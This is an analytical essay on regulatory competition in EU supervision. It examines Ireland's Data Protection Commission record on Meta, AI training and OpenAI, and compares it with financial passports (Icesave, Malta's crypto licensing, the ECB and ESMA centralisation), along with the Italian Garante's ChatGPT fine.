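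That average probably understates the risk, because the firms that move are often the ones with the most to gain, such as companies with a dominant founder or banks about to lose a good rating. A developer whose supervisor was about to order it to withdraw a model would be in a similar position. Because there are so few developers, a single move could put a large part of the industry under a different authority.

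Counting moves also misses how the threat of moving can affect the rules. Delaware changed its corporate law for all its companies after a handful left. A supervisor that fears losing one of its few AI developers could become more lenient even if none of them left.

The harm from a move depends on how much the supervisors differ. Moving to Delaware made little measurable difference to shareholders, perhaps because state company laws were so similar. State and federal bank examiners gave very different ratings under the same rules, and leniency was associated with later bank failures. European data protection authorities also share one law, so they could differ in the same way. But state examiners were lenient even though the banks in the rotation study could not choose who examined them next. If Ireland's Data Protection Commission is lenient for similar reasons, removing companies' choice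 of country would not be enough to make it stricter.

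## Has Ireland been a lenient data protection supervisor?

The DPC has been slow throughout, and until 2023 other European authorities repeatedly pushed it to impose larger fines, mostly on Meta's companies. Since then, they have not formally disputed its biggest fines. It has acted much faster on AI, but mainly through negotiation.

### Complaints and inquiries

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 2,189 cross-border complaints from May 2018 to the end of 2025 and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them, according to its 2025 annual report. Two thirds of those 1,927 came from people who had first complained to another country's authority. The DPC had concluded 1,519 by the end of the period, leaving about 400 open. The backlog grew in 2025, when the DPC received 315 valid complaints and concluded 208.

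Ireland handles a large share of Europe's cases. McMahon's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report Recent Trends* counts 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop in 2025. If Ireland's 208 concluded complaints were counted in the same way, they made up more than a third of the total. Ireland's share of fines was higher, at 46% of the €1.15 billion reported in MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, but nearly all of the Irish amount came from one fine on TikTok.

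Most of these complaints still end in a settlement. In 2025, 163 of 208 did (78%), not much below the 83% that Johnny Ryan found in 2023. EUobserver's *Irish data watchdog pushed Norwegian citizen to settle privacy case with Meta* reports that in April 2026 the DPC asked a Norwegian to settle a complaint about Meta's use of personal data for marketing. The complainant refused. Ekō, the campaign group behind the complaint, argues in *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* that the case was unsuitable for settlement because the practice affects many people.

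Formal inquiries are much rarer. The DPC had 87 open at the end of 2025, 53 of them cross-border. It issued ten final decisions that year, after eleven in 2024 (Dissent, 2025, *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report*). At that rate, it would need more than eight years to clear the open inquiries, even if it started no new ones.

Seven of the DPC's ten decisions in 2025 were cross-border. It fined TikTok in one, issued reprimands in four and found no breach in two. Most of these cases began with one person's complaint, such as a Yahoo user's about old emails that had disappeared. A reprimand is a reasonable response to many of them, so the single fine is weak evidence of leniency.

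The DPC's staff grew from 210 to 251 in 2024, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern*, and reached 295 a year later. Final decisions have not yet increased, although the DPC issued 92 provisional ones in 2025.

### How long a decision takes

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists fines with inquiry numbers that appear to include the year and month the inquiry opened. Ten of the fines on technology companies have such a number. By these dates, the median inquiry took about three years, the fastest 19 months and the slowest more than six years.

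On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed complaints accusing Google and Facebook of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. France's CNIL fined Google €50 million within eight months. Ireland's DPC took four years and seven months to decide the Facebook complaint.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Ireland. The CNIL could act alone because Google's Dublin office did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data, whereas the DPC had to consult the other authorities and then go through the European Data Protection Board's dispute procedure. But the DPC did not send the other authorities its draft Facebook decision until October 2021, so more than three of the four and a half years had passed before they could object to it.

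Companies cause some of the delay too. In 2018 a user asked Meta for data that its automatic download tools left out, and Meta refused. The DPC reached a preliminary draft decision in October 2025. Two months later, before the case had reached the other authorities, Meta challenged the draft in court.

### Why the €4 billion total misleads

By April 2026, the DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines. Thirteen fines on technology companies make up 99.9% of that total, and Meta and its subsidiaries account for 71%.

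The cap on fines rises with revenue, so even a lenient fine on one of these companies can be large. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about €110 billion, and 0.1% of that is €110 million. An authority whose largest company has €1 billion in annual revenue could fine it the 4% maximum and collect only €40 million. Ireland could therefore be much more lenient than other countries and still have the highest total fines in Europe.

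Companies had paid about €20 million in fines, of which €17 million was a single 2022 fine on Meta. Companies were appealing eleven of the thirteen technology fines, and the DPC cannot collect a fine during an appeal.

Most of this is not the DPC's fault. In May 2025 it won a ruling against Meta's request to delay one appeal until an EU court decided another case. Irish judges are still working out basic rules for these appeals, such as whether a company can introduce evidence that it never showed the DPC. Luxembourg has had the problem too. In March 2026 a court there annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

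But slow courts make Ireland attractive to a company choosing where to base itself, just as a lenient regulator would, because the delay matters more to the company than the reason for it.

### Meta's advertising fines, from €59 million to €390 million

Just before the GDPR took effect, Meta changed the terms of Facebook and Instagram, and users had to click "I accept" to keep using the services. Meta argued that each user had a contract for a personalised service that included targeted advertising, and that it therefore did not need separate consent to use people's data for advertising. An Austrian Facebook user and a Belgian Instagram user complained.

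In its draft decisions, the DPC found that Meta had not clearly explained its legal reasoning to users. But it accepted that Meta could in principle rely on a contract, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. It proposed fines of €36 million for Facebook and €23 million for Instagram, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*.

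The other authorities agreed that Meta had been unclear, but wanted higher fines. Ten of the 47 also objected to other parts of the drafts, mainly the argument about the contract. They said that a social network could work without personalised advertising, so the advertising was not necessary for the contract. The DPC replied that personalised advertising was central to the bargain between Meta and its users. Neither side gave way, and the DPC referred the dispute to the Board.

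On 5 December 2022 the Board rejected many of the objections but agreed with the objectors on the contract. It also found that Meta had treated users unfairly, and told the DPC to raise the fines. The final fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, more than six times the draft total. Together they came to about 0.35% of Meta's revenue that year, compared with 0.05% for the draft fines.

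The dispute over the contract mattered more than the size of the fines, because under the Irish drafts Meta could have paid €59 million, explained its use of people's data more clearly and kept using that data for advertising without asking for consent. In July 2023 the EU's highest court took a view close to the Board's in a separate German case. It held that Meta could rely on a contract only if personalised content was objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that it was.

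That makes the DPC's interpretation look wrong, but not necessarily biased. Most of the 47 authorities had not objected to it.

### How often the Board changed Irish drafts

The European Data Protection Board lists twelve binding decisions. Ten of them settled disputes over a lead authority's draft, and eight of those drafts came from the Irish authority. The fines rose in all five Irish cases below.

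| Case | DPC's draft fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, 2022 | €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram advertising, 2022 | €23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook data transfers, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

SCL's *WhatsApp Ireland fined €225 million for GDPR breaches* reports that eight authorities objected in the WhatsApp case. The draft figure comes from Infolaw's *GDPR fines*. The last case concerned Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States. NE Herald's *Facebook fined 1.2 billion euro over mishandling of users data* reports that the Board told the DPC to add a fine to its draft. The resulting fine is still the largest under the GDPR.

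Together, these increases come to at least €1.7 billion, or about 42% of the €4.04 billion total that both the DPC's critics and its defenders cite. Much of that total therefore resulted from other countries' objections. Some of the increase reflects breaches that the Board added, rather than higher fines for those the DPC had already found.

Critics predicted this pattern of pressure towards stricter decisions. It is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because authorities whose residents use a service have little reason to object that a fine on its owner is too high. The Board has also told the French authority to reconsider a fine on the hotel group Accor that another country thought too low. Still, the increases to Irish fines were very large and happened repeatedly.

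The other two binding decisions answered urgent requests from Hamburg and Norway, both about Meta's companies. The stronger result came in October 2023, when the Board responded to Norway's request by ordering the DPC to ban Meta from using personal data for targeted advertising on the legal grounds it then relied on. Ten months after the fines, Meta had still not fully complied.

Since 2023, no Irish case has gone to the Board for a binding decision, yet the DPC has fined Meta €91 million and €251 million, LinkedIn €310 million, TikTok €530 million and Google €400 million. The lack of disputes over these fines is the best evidence in the DPC's favour, because at least one case should have led to a dispute if its draft decisions were still as lenient as in 2021 and 2022. Perhaps the DPC now sets fines that it expects other authorities to accept. If so, their power to object would be effective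 even when they don't use it, and the DPC's strictness would depend on that power.

Smaller disagreements still occur. In 2025 another authority objected to the DPC's draft decision on Microsoft's handling of a user's request for their data, and the DPC revised the draft without involving the Board.

### What the EU courts have said about the Board's power

In its decisions on Meta's advertising, the Board also told the DPC to open new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were using sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The DPC refused, saying the Board could not order an "open-ended and speculative investigation", and sued to have that part of the decisions annulled.

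The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled against the DPC on 29 January 2025. It held that other authorities can object to the scope of an investigation as well as to its conclusions, and that the Board can then order the lead authority to investigate further and produce a new draft decision.

Without the ruling, a lenient lead authority could investigate one narrow question, find little wrong, and leave the Board unable to look at anything else. The ruling does not fix the delay, because the Board still has to wait for a draft decision.

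The DPC's decision to sue is harder to interpret. Critics saw a regulator going to court to avoid investigating the companies it supervises. The DPC said the case was about its independence, and any national authority might resist orders from Brussels about what to investigate.

In the WhatsApp fine case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on 10 February 2026 that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly in the EU courts. According to a summary by the law firm Chrysostomides, the court reasoned that the decision was binding and left the national authorities no discretion to depart from it. The ruling confirms the Board's power over the DPC but also gives companies another way to challenge the Board's decisions.

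Meta and WhatsApp have other challenges pending against the Board, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, including one against the decision that led to the €390 million in advertising fines. If Meta wins, that will mean the Board went too far, which will weaken some of the case that Ireland has been lenient.

### A former Meta lobbyist becomes a commissioner

In October 2025 Niamh Sweeney became the DPC's third commissioner. She had been Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and later worked on European policy for WhatsApp. Noyb objected, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that the selection process lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that member states appoint their own data protection authorities. The Irish government pointed to the open competition Sweeney had won.

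The reply addresses who had the right to make the appointment but not the conflict of interest. Meta's companies account for most of the DPC's fines by value, and nearly all of those fines are under appeal. But someone who has worked inside Meta may know which of its explanations to distrust, so the appointment could make the DPC better at its job. The DPC has three commissioners, so Sweeney cannot decide a case alone.

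Sweeney's effect will not show in the fines for some time. At the DPC's usual pace, an inquiry opened in the month Sweeney was appointed would end in late 2028. The large fine on Google in September 2026 is not much evidence either way, because the inquiry behind it began years earlier.

### Meta's pause on AI training

In June 2024 Meta was about to start training its AI models on public posts by adults in the EU on Facebook and Instagram. noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries, and about a week later Meta agreed to the DPC's request to pause.

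The pause lasted almost a year. The DPC used the time to ask the Board for its opinion on AI models, and Meta revised its plans. It gave users a longer notice period, made the objection form easier to use and available inside its apps, and added filters to the training data and the models' outputs. It also began removing identifying details from the data. Training resumed in May 2025 under conditions that, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal.

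In Meta's case, the result was not obviously more lenient than other institutions would have accepted. Meta still trains its AI on people's public posts unless they object, whereas the privacy group noyb wanted it to ask for consent first. But in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training, after a preliminary finding that it was lawful.

The delay hurt Meta, which was racing to improve its models, so it is better evidence for supervision before launch than a rewritten help page. But it does not settle whether the training is legal. The DPC says that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data, and has asked for a report on how well the safeguards work once a training run is complete.

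### The court action over Grok

X did not consult the DPC in the same way before it began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In August 2024 the DPC applied urgently to Ireland's High Court to stop the company. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI product before. X agreed to permanently stop using the posts at issue, and the case ended in September.

An authority afraid of upsetting technology companies would be unlikely to have done this. A sceptic could answer that X had already cut much of its Dublin staff, so Ireland risked fewer jobs than it would in a dispute with Meta or Google.

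After the agreement, the DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into whether X had a legal basis for using the posts to train Grok and whether it told users enough. The DPC was still collecting information at the end of the year. If the inquiry takes the median three years, the decision will come in spring 2028, by which time X will probably have replaced the models concerned several times. In early 2026 the DPC opened its second Grok inquiry, into sexualised images.

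The DPC stopped one use of data within weeks, but may need years to decide whether a similar use was legal. None of the fines on its April 2026 list concerned training an AI model.

### Commitments that set no precedent

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that companies for which it is the lead authority had promised not to train AI models on private messages. In the same statement, it raised concerns about sensitive data, such as health records that an AI agent might see when a user connects it to another app. Several companies have promised not to train on such data, but talks on this point continue.

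On substance, this is a strong result. Private messages would be valuable training data, and the companies gave them up before the DPC had opened a public inquiry or imposed a fine. This outcome is hard to reconcile with the claim that Ireland never makes companies give up anything valuable.

But without the companies' names or the text of their commitments, the public cannot check the result or find out whether a particular chatbot is covered. The commitments bind only the companies that made them. The DPC has said publicly that such training breaks the GDPR, so every developer knows what to expect in Ireland, but no court has tested that view, and other authorities have had no draft decision to object to.

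A formal decision would set out the facts and the legal reasoning, and other companies and authorities could rely on it. But it would take much longer and might not take effect for years. In April 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to make its data transfers to China comply with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. TikTok appealed, and in November the High Court paused the orders until it decides the appeal, on condition that TikTok tell users more about the transfers.

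The commitments are therefore probably better than an order would have been for users whose messages would otherwise have been used for training. The DPC could get some benefits of both approaches by publishing the commitments and opening an inquiry into the legal question, as it later did with X.

Other authorities have not done better at setting precedents on AI. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, before OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary. By March 2026 none of them had published a final decision, although OpenAI's move to Ireland may have stopped some of the cases. Formal enforcement against AI developers is slow across Europe, and the DPC has at least obtained changes to products while its inquiries continue.

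## Financial passports: does home-country supervision turn lenient?

European financial firms have been choosing their home supervisor since the early 1990s, so finance has a much longer record than data protection. In that time, one small country failed to control a bank that took deposits from savers abroad, and another licensed a crypto firm with serious unresolved problems. The euro area has since ended the choice for the largest banks.

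### How a licence in one country opens the others

Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's law on crypto firms, a passport works like this:

1. The firm picks a home country and applies to its financial authority. It needs a registered office there and has to do some of its business there, but its managers can work from another EU country.
2. The home authority examines the firm's managers, finances, computer systems and business plan. Once the application is complete, it has 40 working days to grant or refuse a licence.
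3. The firm lists the other countries it wants to serve. The home authority has ten working days to notify the authorities there, known as host authorities.
4. The firm can start business in those countries once it hears that the notice has gone out, and at the latest 15 days after sending its list.

The hosts have no vote on the licence, so Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* describes the home authority as a gatekeeper for the whole single market. A host that suspects irregularities has to report them to the home authority and to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market regulators. If the problem continues, the host can act to protect local clients, including by stopping the firm's business in its territory. The home authority can then take the dispute to ESMA.

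This gives other countries less influence than the GDPR does, because they can object to a draft decision by Ireland's DPC but not to a draft Maltese licence. But a financial supervisor has leverage that the DPC lacks. A crypto firm needs a licence before it can open, whereas OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to launch ChatGPT in Europe.

### Icesave

Iceland is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, so its banks have passports too. In October 2006 Landsbanki, one of the country's three big banks, began offering British savers a high-interest online account called Icesave. It opened Icesave in the Netherlands in May 2008.

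Landsbanki ran the accounts through branches, which are legally part of the parent bank, so Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority was responsible for judging whether the bank was sound. The British authority shared responsibility only for the London branch's liquidity (having enough cash to meet withdrawals).

Landsbanki failed on 7 October 2008. About 340,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands had savings in its Icesave accounts, more than the population of Iceland at the time.

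| | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Savings at risk | About £4.5 billion | About €1.7 billion |
| Part under Iceland's guarantee | £2.35 billion | €1.3 billion |
| Who supervised the bank's solvency | Iceland | Iceland |
| Who first repaid savers | British deposit scheme and Treasury, in full | Dutch deposit scheme, up to €100,000 each |

Iceland's deposit scheme guaranteed the first €20,887 of each person's savings, about £16,000 at the time. For a British saver with £60,000 in Icesave, Iceland's scheme owed the first £16,000 and the British scheme covered the next £34,000. The Treasury decided to pay the last £10,000. In practice, Britain paid the whole £60,000 and then asked Iceland to repay the first £16,000.

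The British and Dutch claims on Iceland came to about €4 billion, nearly half of the country's yearly output, and Iceland's guarantee fund could cover only a small fraction of the claims. Icelandic voters rejected repayment deals in 2010 and 2011. In January 2013 the EFTA Court, which rules on European Economic Area law for Iceland, held that the Icelandic state did not have to make up the shortfall.

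An emergency law put depositors ahead of Landsbanki's other creditors, and by January 2016 the bank's own assets had repaid the deposits in full, so most of the loss fell on bondholders. But for more than seven years, British and Dutch public money was at risk in a bank whose solvency neither country had supervised.

### A lenient supervisor or a small one

Penalties may be equally rare under a lenient supervisor, which finds problems and lets them pass, and an overstretched one, which may be too small relative to the firm to find problems or act on them.

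Icesave is mostly a case of a supervisor lacking capacity rather than being lenient. The argument about host states' incentives predicts leniency when the harm falls abroad, and Icesave's savers were abroad. But Iceland also had strong reason to restrain its three big banks, because their assets had grown to roughly nine times the country's yearly output and their collapse caused a severe recession at home. A Special Investigation Commission set up by Iceland's parliament reported in 2010 that the supervisor lacked the staff and experience for banks of that size. It also criticised the supervisor for rarely taking formal action when it found breaches, so there was some leniency too.

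More examiners would have helped, but Iceland was also too small to rescue the banks. Its central bank could print only krónur, but the savers wanted pounds and euros.

Other countries can correct a lenient supervisor by overruling it, but that does little good if nobody has examined the firm properly. In that case the supervisor needs more people or the firm needs a different supervisor. Britain's authority tried to change the supervisor in 2008, when it pressed Landsbanki to move the Icesave accounts into a British subsidiary with its own capital and a British licence, but the bank failed first. Kaupthing, another of the three banks, already held its British online savings in such a subsidiary. Kaupthing failed too, and Britain again had to protect the savers, but this time it had at least supervised the company that owed them the money.

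### A Maltese crypto licence

MiCA's rules for crypto firms took effect on 30 December 2024, and Malta was among the first countries to grant licences. In April 2025 ESMA's board began a review of one of Malta's licences. ESMA published a summary on 10 July without naming the firm.

The reviewers found that the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had approved the firm while several important problems remained open. According to HSF Kramer's *ESMA sharpens MiCA implementation*, the MFSA had not properly assessed the firm's computer systems or how it kept customers' crypto-assets safe. Money-laundering cases were also unresolved, and the MFSA's assessment of the business model and conflicts of interest had gaps. The MFSA responded suitably to incidents after it issued the licence, but the reviewers thought it should have taken some of those steps before granting it.

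Because of the passport, a firm that gets a licence by promising to fix its security later can serve customers across the EU within weeks, even if the problems remain. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* quotes the reviewers as saying it was "unclear" why the MFSA had not used the licensing process to get key deficiencies fixed first.

According to BusinessNow.mt, ESMA reviewed Malta's supervisor, the MFSA, in three areas. The MFSA fully met expectations for staff and resources, largely met them for supervision after licensing, and only partially met them for licensing itself. Since ESMA was satisfied with its resources, the MFSA, unlike Iceland's supervisor, seems to have had the means to be stricter without using them.

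Malta also has a motive to be lenient. It has about one eight-hundredth of the EU's population, so it would bear even less of the harm from weak supervision than Ireland would. Christopher Buttigieg, the MFSA's head of supervision, told BusinessNow.mt that the government decided in 2017 that it wanted a new "pillar of the economy" based on the technology behind crypto. He said ESMA's recommendations would make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision". A supervisor that thinks about attracting companies may find it harder to turn them away.

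But this was one licence, and ESMA did not review a French or German one in the same way. By mid-2025 Germany and the Netherlands had each licensed more crypto firms than Malta, although several large international exchanges, including OKX and Crypto.com, had chosen Malta. Still, the Maltese finding looks less isolated given that in 2018 the European Banking Authority, ESMA's counterpart for banks, concluded that Malta's anti-money-laundering unit had broken EU law in its supervision of Pilatus Bank.

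### Malta's reply

The MFSA welcomed the review. It replied that it had supervised crypto firms since 2018, long before MiCA, and that this experience had let it process applications efficiently (MFSA, 2025). Buttigieg added that more than 180 crypto companies had once registered in Malta, and only 13 of them got a licence under the old national rules. The MFSA grew from 230 staff in 2018 to 550 in 2025, and it gave itself until the end of September 2025 to carry out the recommendations.

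Malta kept only 13 of the 180 crypto firms, which is the best point in its favour, because an authority that wanted such firms regardless of quality would have kept more. However, many of the 180 may never have applied, and losing weak applicants does a country little harm. The MFSA's record of penalties is less impressive. In 2024 it took 134 enforcement actions across all the financial firms it supervises and imposed €926,485 in penalties, an average of less than €7,000 per action. It says it puts more emphasis on getting firms to fix problems, much as the DPC does.

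Two months after the review, the market authorities of France, Italy and Austria asked for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. According to the French AMF's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025), national authorities had supervised crypto markets very differently in MiCA's first months, and direct supervision is "the only way to avoid opportunistic choices between countries for authorisation". In their position paper, published by Austria's FMA, the three authorities object that MiCA gives ESMA little more than reports from national authorities.

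They also warned that without reform, host authorities might have to use their emergency powers against firms licensed elsewhere. The French authority's president compared blocking a passport to an "atomic weapon". Hosts seldom do it, probably because threatening to break up the single market is too drastic a way to correct one hasty licence.

Austria supported the change even though it had licensed the European business of Bybit, one of the world's largest exchanges, and could lose supervision of it to ESMA. Malta was opposed. Its regulator, the MFSA, told Reuters that centralisation would only add a "layer of bureaucracy" and make Europe less competitive, according to The Star's *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision* (2025). The MFSA also argued that nine months of MiCA was too short a time to judge the results. That is a reasonable point, but waiting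 is riskier when a firm licensed too early already has customers in many countries.

### Firms that left London

Brexit forced many firms to choose a supervisor at about the same time. London firms were going to lose their EU passports, so they needed a licence in one of the remaining EU countries to keep their customers there. Those countries competed for these firms. In March 2017 an Irish minister, Eoghan Murphy, complained to the European Commission that rival financial centres were undercutting Ireland.

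The cheapest plan for a firm was to open a small office in Dublin or Luxembourg, get a licence there, and leave the real work in London. ESMA published an opinion against this on 31 May 2017, setting out nine principles for national authorities. It told them to check why a firm had chosen their country and to refuse "letter-box entities", companies that exist mainly on paper. A firm could still pass work to London, but its EU office had to keep control of that work and remain accountable for it.

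ESMA added three opinions in July 2017 that went into more detail. In the one on fund managers, it told national authorities to examine more closely any firm, even a small one, with fewer than three full-time equivalent staff in the country to manage investments and risk or to oversee the companies doing that work. ESMA also created a forum where national authorities discussed individual firms' applications, so that a firm turned away in one country could not easily present a weaker plan in another.

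The opinions were not binding, and the problem persisted. When the European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed 264 trading desks that international banks had set up in the euro area, it found that about 70% used "back-to-back" booking, in which a bank in Frankfurt, for example, would sell a client a financial contract and immediately pass the risk to a sister company, often in London. In 2022 the ECB identified 56 desks, about a fifth of the total, where it wanted banks to put more staff and risk control in the euro area.

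There is little sign that the firms all rushed to one lenient place. The think tank New Financial counted more than 440 firms that had moved something to the EU by 2021. Dublin attracted 135 of them, Paris 102, Luxembourg 95, Frankfurt 63 and Amsterdam 48. Fund managers tended to go to Dublin and Luxembourg, banks to Frankfurt and trading platforms to Amsterdam, which mostly reflects what each city was already good at. ESMA's opinions may have helped prevent a rush by making supervisors more alike, but the firms' other reasons for moving were enough to explain the pattern.

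Staffing rules matter for AI developers. The GDPR sets no minimum number of staff for a main establishment, and no body like ESMA's forum examined OpenAI's move to Dublin beforehand.

### The European Central Bank takes over the largest banks

Staffing rules still leave the firm free to choose its supervisor. The euro area removed that choice for its largest banks on 4 November 2014, when the ECB became their supervisor. A bank comes under the ECB if it meets any of these tests:

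- It has more than €30 billion in assets.
- It has more than €5 billion in assets, and they exceed 20% of its country's yearly output.
- It is one of the three largest banks in its country.
- It has more than €5 billion in assets and does a large share of its business in other participating countries.
- It has asked for or received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds.

The ECB began by directly supervising 120 banking groups and now supervises a little over 110, which hold more than four fifths of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks, and the ECB can take over any of them if it sees a need. Landsbanki, whose assets were more than twice Iceland's output, would have met several of the tests for direct ECB supervision if Iceland had belonged to the system.

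A joint team of ECB and national examiners supervises each large bank. The national examiners provide some local knowledge, while the team's leader works for the ECB and is usually from a different country than the bank. If a large German bank moved its headquarters to Madrid, some of its examiners would change, but the ECB would still supervise it.

A bank outside the euro area can still choose to move into it. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki in October 2018, after Sweden planned to raise the fees that banks pay towards future rescues. Nordea expected to save about €1 billion over time. So the bank sought better terms and found them under the central supervisor.

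### Was the ECB stricter?

Before taking over supervision, the ECB checked the accounts of 130 banks together with the national authorities, and concluded that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion in total. It found 25 banks short of capital. National supervisors had accepted those valuations, which suggests some leniency, though the ECB also applied a common standard that they did not have.

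Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig made a cleaner comparison in *Supranational Supervision* (2022). Large banks use their own models, which supervisors must approve, to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. Those estimates determine how much capital the banks must hold against each loan. The study compared banks under the ECB with banks that stayed under national supervision, when both had lent to the same company. The company is equally risky whoever lends to it, so differences between the banks' customers don't affect the comparison.

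Banks under the ECB had to increase the capital they held against the same borrower, relative to banks the ECB did not supervise. The study also found that national supervisors had treated larger banks more favourably, and that the ECB removed this bias. This agrees with the American evidence that state examiners rated banks more generously than federal examiners did. It also fits the critics' account of why a country protects its biggest firms, although national supervisors may instead have found the largest banks' models too complicated to challenge.

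The change had drawbacks. Banks' models became less informative about risk under the ECB, probably because a common approach leaves less room for local knowledge. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks, which the ECB did not supervise directly. Companies that relied on the more strictly supervised banks had lower sales, investment and employment. Stricter supervision is therefore not automatically better, and applying it only to large firms can shift some of the risk to smaller ones.

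Carlo Altavilla and colleagues (2020) found a more favourable effect using loan records from 15 European credit registers. Central supervision reduced lending to very risky companies and increased it to companies that had kept up with their payments. Both studies find that moving supervision to the ECB changed how banks behaved.

### The new authority for money laundering

The ECB does not supervise banks' controls against money laundering, so national authorities still do. Their supervision proved weak at Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch handled about €200 billion for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015. Danske said in 2018 that much of this money was suspicious. The Danish and Estonian authorities each blamed the other for failing to stop it.

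In April 2019 the European Banking Authority considered a proposal to find that both authorities had broken EU law. Its board, made up of national supervisors who knew their own authorities might face the same accusation, rejected the proposal.

The EU has since created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, which began work in July 2025 and has no record to assess yet. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 of the riskiest financial groups that operate in at least six EU countries. It will supervise at least one group from each member state, so no country can keep all its firms away from the central authority. An executive board of a chair and five independent members will make decisions about the firms AMLA supervises directly, so national supervisors will not have to judge one another.

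### Crypto supervision in late 2026

The Commission proposed a similar transfer for crypto on 4 December 2025. Under its plan, ESMA would supervise all crypto firms in the EU, as well as the most important trading venues (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Commission argued that this would make application of the rules more consistent and reduce duplication between countries, according to a note from the Council of the EU.

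The plan has shrunk since then. In June 2026 Markus Ferber, the German MEP responsible for part of the package, proposed leaving small crypto firms with national authorities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament ECON Committee publishes draft reports on MISP package* (2026). On 9 October the finance ministers agreed that only the most significant cross-border firms should move to ESMA straight away, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, gives an estimate of ten to fifteen firms.

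A new executive board at ESMA, again with a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about these firms. But according to Mulder, the ministers want national authorities to be able to pause most of these decisions. The Maltese authority would then have a say in how ESMA treats a firm that had once chosen Malta. The Danske vote is a reason to doubt that national supervisors would use this power only against bad decisions.

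Belgium was the only country to abstain. It wanted to keep supervising Euroclear, the Brussels company that holds most of the Russian state assets frozen in the EU, because Belgian taxpayers might have to pay if Russia got them back. This is the reverse of the Icesave problem, because here the country that might bear the cost insists on supervising the firm.

The ECB disagreed with the ministers. In November it supported moving supervision of all crypto firms to ESMA, including licensing and penalties, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). It also criticised MiCA's current test for whether a firm is significant, which is mainly whether it has 15 million active users in the EU. The ECB wants the test to also count how much customer money a firm holds and how much it trades, since both can be very large even at a firm with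 fewer users.

Parliament still has to agree its position before it can negotiate with the ministers. PwC Legal's *MISP moves into political negotiation* considers a system limited to significant firms a plausible outcome, and points out that a growing firm would then change supervisor when it crossed the threshold. Until then, it could still pick its home country, so a new exchange with a few million customers could choose Malta just as it could in 2025.

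## How OpenAI's Irish subsidiary ended the Italian case against ChatGPT

OpenAI could launch in Europe before it had a lead supervisor, which a crypto firm cannot do. It released ChatGPT there in November 2022 without a European office, and got a lead supervisor, in Ireland, more than fourteen months later. By then Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was already investigating it. The Garante still fined OpenAI, but in March 2026 a court annulled the fine because the case should have gone to Ireland.

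### From a software bug to a €15 million fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, including 440 in Italy. OpenAI reported the breach only to Ireland's DPC, on 23 March, and incorporated OpenAI Ireland Limited the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said it had been about to set up an Irish subsidiary as its only EU establishment, and had assumed that the DPC would tell the other authorities.

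The Garante learned of the bug from the press. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off access there. Twelve days later the Garante suspended the order on nine conditions. By the end of April OpenAI had published an explanation of how it trained its models, given people a form for objecting, and started asking new users for their date of birth, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again.

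The last condition was a campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites to tell people that OpenAI had probably used their data for training. OpenAI was supposed to agree on the content with the Garante first. Instead, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers. The Garante objected strongly.

On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. Twenty days later, the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment. The Garante carried on and held a hearing in April. On 2 November it imposed a €15 million fine for five breaches and ordered a new six-month information campaign.

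| Breach | Date or period concerned |
|---|---|
| Not reporting the data breach to the Garante | 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour limit ran out |
| No documented legal basis for training on personal data | 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT launched |
| An unclear and incomplete privacy policy | Up to 30 March 2023 |
| No check on users' ages | Up to 30 March 2023 |
| Not running the information campaign as ordered | 15 May 2023, the deadline |

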